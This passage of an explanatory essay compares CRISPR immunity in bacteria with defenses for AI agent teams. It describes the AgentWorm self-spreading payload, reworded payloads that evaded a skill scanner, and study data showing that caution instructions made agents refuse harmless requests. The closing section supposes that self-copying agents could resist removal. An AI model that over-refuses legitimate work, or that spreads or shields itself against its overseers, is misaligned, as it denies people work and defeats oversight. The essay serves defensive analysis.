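The risk of attacking itself limits how quickly a cell should acquire spacers. *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems* simulated competition between strains that acquired spacers at different rates during a phage outbreak. Strains with intermediate rates did best, and at very high rates the bacteria died out from attacking themselves.

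Some costs of immunity appear only during an infection. In *Phage gene expression and host responses lead to infection-dependent costs*, researchers exposed *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* to a phage every day. The bacteria first became immune through CRISPR, but mutants that the phage could not attach to gradually replaced them. CRISPR destroys a phage only after it has entered the cell, and by then the cell may have begun to express the phage's genes.

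### Giving up immunity to gain a gene

A defense that keeps out harmful DNA can also keep out DNA that the cell needs. Jiang, Maniv and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Dealing with the Evolutionary Downside of CRISPR Immunity*. They grew the strain of *Staphylococcus epidermidis* whose CRISPR system blocks a plasmid carrying antibiotic resistance in the presence of the antibiotic, so only cells that acquired the plasmid could survive. Using ten times as many cells as in earlier work, they found a few survivors.

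In all 111 survivors that the researchers analysed, the cell's immunity was broken and the plasmid's target was unchanged, so the plasmid had not escaped the way phages do, by mutating. About half of the survivors (55) had lost the entire CRISPR region, in one case along with more than a tenth of the genome. Another 14 had lost the spacer against the plasmid and could in principle acquire a new one. In nearly all the others, a smaller mutation had disabled the Cas proteins.

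These mutants probably existed before the plasmid arrived. Ten samples from one culture produced between 93 and 187 survivors per millilitre, whereas ten cultures grown separately produced between 80 and 907. The wider spread among separate cultures is expected if mutations happen at random during growth, because an early mutant leaves many descendants. Jiang and colleagues estimate that between one cell in 10,000 and one in 1,000 loses its immunity in each generation. They put the chance of a suitable mutation in the plasmid at one in ten million at most, so the host nearly always changes first.

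Losing CRISPR often did the cells no harm in the laboratory. Of six mutants that competed with the original strain, two grew 5% to 10% worse, three did equally well and one did about 5% better.

Hospitals may have selected for the same loss. *Multidrug-Resistant Enterococci Lack CRISPR-cas* (Palmer and Gilmore, 2010) examined 48 strains of the gut bacterium *Enterococcus faecalis*. Only two of the 22 strains that resisted several antibiotics had a complete CRISPR system, compared with just over half of the others. All eight strains that resisted vancomycin, a last-line drug, lacked one. Palmer and Gilmore suggest that antibiotic use favored strains with weakened defenses because they could take up resistance genes. But many of the resistant strains are close relatives, so the pattern may reflect a few losses long ago rather than 20 separate ones.

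If CRISPR generally kept useful genes out, species with more active systems should show less gene transfer. Gophna, Kristensen and colleagues (2015), in *No evidence of inhibition of horizontal gene transfer by CRISPR-Cas*, found no significant relationship between the length of the CRISPR array, which they used as a sign of activity, and three measures of recent transfer. They propose that the effect occurs within populations but disappears over evolutionary timescales. That would fit both the enterococci and Wheatley and MacLean's finding that strains of *P. aeruginosa* with active CRISPR carry fewer mobile elements.

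Liu, Botelho and Iranzo (2025), in *Timescale and genetic linkage explain the variable impact of defense systems*, studied seven kinds of defense in 197 species and found that most had no significant effect on gene transfer. When a lineage gained a defense, it also gained mobile DNA in the same stretch of its history more than 95% of the time, compared with 71% expected by chance. Because the two tend to arrive together, a newly acquired defense is usually associated with more foreign DNA. Only lineages that had kept a defense for a long time tended to show less transfer, and many lineages lose the defense before then.

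### Why a rare or perfect defense disappears

Even a useful defense may fail to get established. *It is unclear how important CRISPR-Cas systems are for protecting natural populations* (Westra and Levin, 2020) simulated a few bacteria with CRISPR entering a large population without it while phages attacked both. CRISPR became established in only 2 of 200 runs when one cell in 1,000 had it at the start, and in none when one in 10,000 did. The larger population was much more likely to produce a mutant that phages could not attach to, and that mutant's descendants then took over.

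*Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* argues that a perfect defense is unstable because once the parasites are gone, it brings no benefit but still uses resources. Cells with a defense that uses fewer resources but lets some parasites through then do better, and the parasites can return. An operator who has paid for a filter for two years without seeing an attack is in a similar position.

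Destroying foreign DNA can even kill a bacterium. Some bacteria repeatedly puncture their neighbours to deliver a plasmid, which carries genes that protect its new host from further punctures. *DNA defense systems become a fitness liability during plasmid conjugation* describes how cells that destroy the plasmid on arrival never get this protection and die from the punctures.

### What defenses cost agents

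Defenses such as CaMeL and Progent add computation and delay because they need extra tokens or model calls. False alarms take up staff time and hold back legitimate messages. A sandbox that discards an agent's changes to its own instructions also discards the useful ones, much as CRISPR keeps out a plasmid the cell needs.

The loss of cooperation is harder to see, because an agent that refuses a reasonable request looks cautious. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested their vaccines for effects on both security and cooperation. For security, they simulated a chemical laboratory in which an attacker told one of the seven agents to cause a reaction that would destroy the equipment. They ran 36 simulations for each defense on each of five OpenAI models and counted how often the laboratory survived. They tested cooperation separately by giving six harmless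 but unusual requests to each of 30 agents with realistic message histories.

Both instructions in the table told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to counteract the spread. In both vaccines' false memories, the agent refused a malicious request, and in the active version it also warned its colleagues.

| Defense | Laboratory survived | Unusual harmless requests accepted |
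|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instruction | 87% | 52% |
| Active instruction | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

On average, only the instructions reduced cooperation. The effect was greatest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That model's laboratory survived every time with either instruction or with the passive vaccine, so measuring security alone would not have distinguished these three defenses. But the share of unusual requests the model accepted fell from 92% to 26% with the passive instruction and to 17% with the active one, while it stayed at 92% with the passive vaccine.

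Vaccines were less reliable on weaker models. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, whose laboratory survived half the time with or without it. All the models date from 2024, the attacks were simple, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well a team works together. Peigné and colleagues suggest instead measuring what the whole team achieves.

Those results don't show how much the written warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested would reduce cooperation. That warning is also an instruction, but it may cause fewer refusals than a general call for caution because it covers only requests that ask an agent to do something and pass the request on.

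Security doesn't always reduce performance. *Architecture matters for multi-agent security* varied the roles, connections and memory of agent teams across six models and three tests of misuse. A team's security did not correlate with its performance, and the arrangement of connections that was safest in one setting was the riskiest in another. Operators may therefore find safer designs that sacrifice little performance, but they would have to test each design on their own tasks.

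### Controls that operators leave off

OpenClaw's sandbox, which operators could already switch on, stopped AgentWorm completely. The paper *AgentWorm* collected every OpenClaw configuration file it could find on GitHub in April 2026, 104 in total. Of the 82 usable files, none had the sandbox switched on, and only three restricted which commands the agent could run.

Many of these operators had thought about security. Of 36 backups of configurations people had used, 29 required a login to access the agent. A login keeps strangers from taking control of the agent, but it does not stop a payload in a message or skill package that the agent reads during an authorised session.

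People who publish their configuration may be less careful than those who don't, and large companies probably keep theirs private. The sample is also small. None of the 36 backups used the sandbox, but the true share among similar users could still be nearly 10%.

Operators who start from templates inherit the same gaps, as a daughter cell inherits a chromosome without CRISPR. The developers scanned 393 ready-made SOUL.md files from two popular collections and found that 55% contained no security rules. Others had rules such as never recording passwords, but none had a rule for protecting the agent's own configuration from other agents' instructions.

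Some operators had tried stricter settings and abandoned them. The developers found 14 reports of problems with OpenClaw's command approval system. One operator spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to a weaker setting. Another report showed that permanently approving one harmless command also approved the program that runs all other commands, so users could lose the protection without knowing it. As with the staphylococci, it was easier for the host to drop the defense than for everything useful to arrive in a form the defense would accept.

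### Who pays for a defense and who benefits

A defense that one operator installs also protects other operators' agents, so each operator has a reason to wait for others to install it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) accordingly lists incentive design among the tools for securing interactions between agents.

Suppose 1,000 operators each run one agent. The agents meet at random, R0 is 2, and an agent can catch the payload again after a reset. An infected agent costs its operator $100 a month, and a perfect defense costs $20 a month.

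| Coverage | Undefended agents infected at any time | Average monthly loss without the defense | Total monthly cost to all operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | $50 | $50,000 |
| 20% | 37.5% | $37.50 | $34,000 |
| 37.5% | 20% | $20 | $20,000 |
| 50% | 0% | $0 | $10,000 |

The first operators to install the defense pay $20 a month to avoid an average loss of $50. But each installation makes the payload rarer, and at 37.5% coverage the remaining operators lose an average of only $20 a month without the defense. Installing it would save them nothing, so coverage stops there and the payload persists. At 50%, the critical coverage, the payload would die out and the operators' total costs would be half what they are at 37.5%.

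In this example, each additional defended agent reduces the number of infected agents by one on average, which saves $100 a month. At 37.5% coverage, only $20 of that goes to the operator who pays for the defense, and the other $80 goes to everyone else. A lower price narrows the gap in coverage but doesn't close it. At $5 a month, coverage would settle at about 47%.

The gap is wider if the payload mostly harms other people. If it steals from customers, for instance, and the agent's owner bears only $30 of the $100, the owner never loses more than $15 a month by going without the defense, so no owner would pay $20 for it. The owner of an asymptomatic carrier has even less reason to act. A company that ran all 1,000 agents would not have this problem, because it would receive the whole benefit.

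Incentives probably explain only part of what the survey found. Restricting an agent's commands mainly protects its owner, because it prevents damage but barely slows the spread of the code. If operators were only neglecting controls that mainly benefit others, this one should have been common, but only three files used it. Inconvenience and default settings seem to matter at least as much.

### Defaults, marketplaces and liability

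*AgentWorm* recommends that harnesses come with the sandbox on by default, which would protect operators who never change their settings. Microsoft took a similar step after the Blaster worm. Windows XP's firewall had been off by default until a 2004 update turned it on.

Operators will keep a secure default on only if they can work with it. If half the operators in the example turned the sandbox off because it discarded their agents' notes, coverage would be right at the threshold. A default that locks only the instruction files might protect less, but operators might leave it on more often.

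Hermes Agent has a built-in scanner that checks skill packages before installation. It blocked the original versions of AgentWorm's payloads every time, but three reworded versions all passed without a warning. The adapted attack still succeeded less often than on OpenClaw, partly because Hermes loads the full text of a skill only when the agent needs it.

Marketplaces can protect many users with one decision. ClawHub scans skill packages for malware but doesn't require anyone to review them. AgentWorm's developers recommend mandatory analysis of every package, signatures from publishers, and a separate permission for each thing a skill may do. These rules would cover AgentWorm's most successful attack route, and no operator could avoid the burden by leaving it to others. They would also delay honest publishers, and the developers did not test how many hostile packages the rules would stop.

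Liability would make operators take into account the $80 that they ignore in the example. If they had to compensate others for infections their agents caused, more of them would find the defense worth its price. A court would first need to know which agent had infected which, and this is hard to trace when a payload travels in shared files that many agents have edited. Lineage records would help, but operators who expected to be sued might not keep them. Holding harness makers responsible for unsafe defaults may be more practical, since there are far fewer makers than operators and they can change the settings for everyone.

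### Immunity in populations that nobody controls

A defense benefits whatever carries it, which in bacteria is sometimes the invading DNA. Sünderhauf, Ringger and colleagues (2026), in *CRISPR-Cas is beneficial in plasmid competition, but limited by competitor toxin–antitoxin activity*, studied plasmids that carry their own CRISPR systems and use them against rival plasmids. A cell with such a plasmid contains an immune system that helps one piece of foreign DNA keep out another.

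Agents that copied themselves without permission could benefit from immunity in the same way. This is an inference from how the defenses work, and none of the experiments on agents tests it. Such a population could accept only messages signed by its own members, lock its instruction files against outside changes and restore altered copies from a backup. A warning against self-spreading requests would also lead its members to refuse a cure that spread from agent to agent. The epidemic threshold applies to the cure as well, so a cure with an R0 of 2 would die out if more than half of the population rejected it.

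People trying to remove the population would then need methods that work without the agents reading anything, such as shutting down the machines or closing the accounts that pay for them. If the agents ran on a company's hosted model, the company could cut off their access. Agents running open-weight models on hijacked computers would be harder to stop, and every copy would have any resistance trained into the weights.
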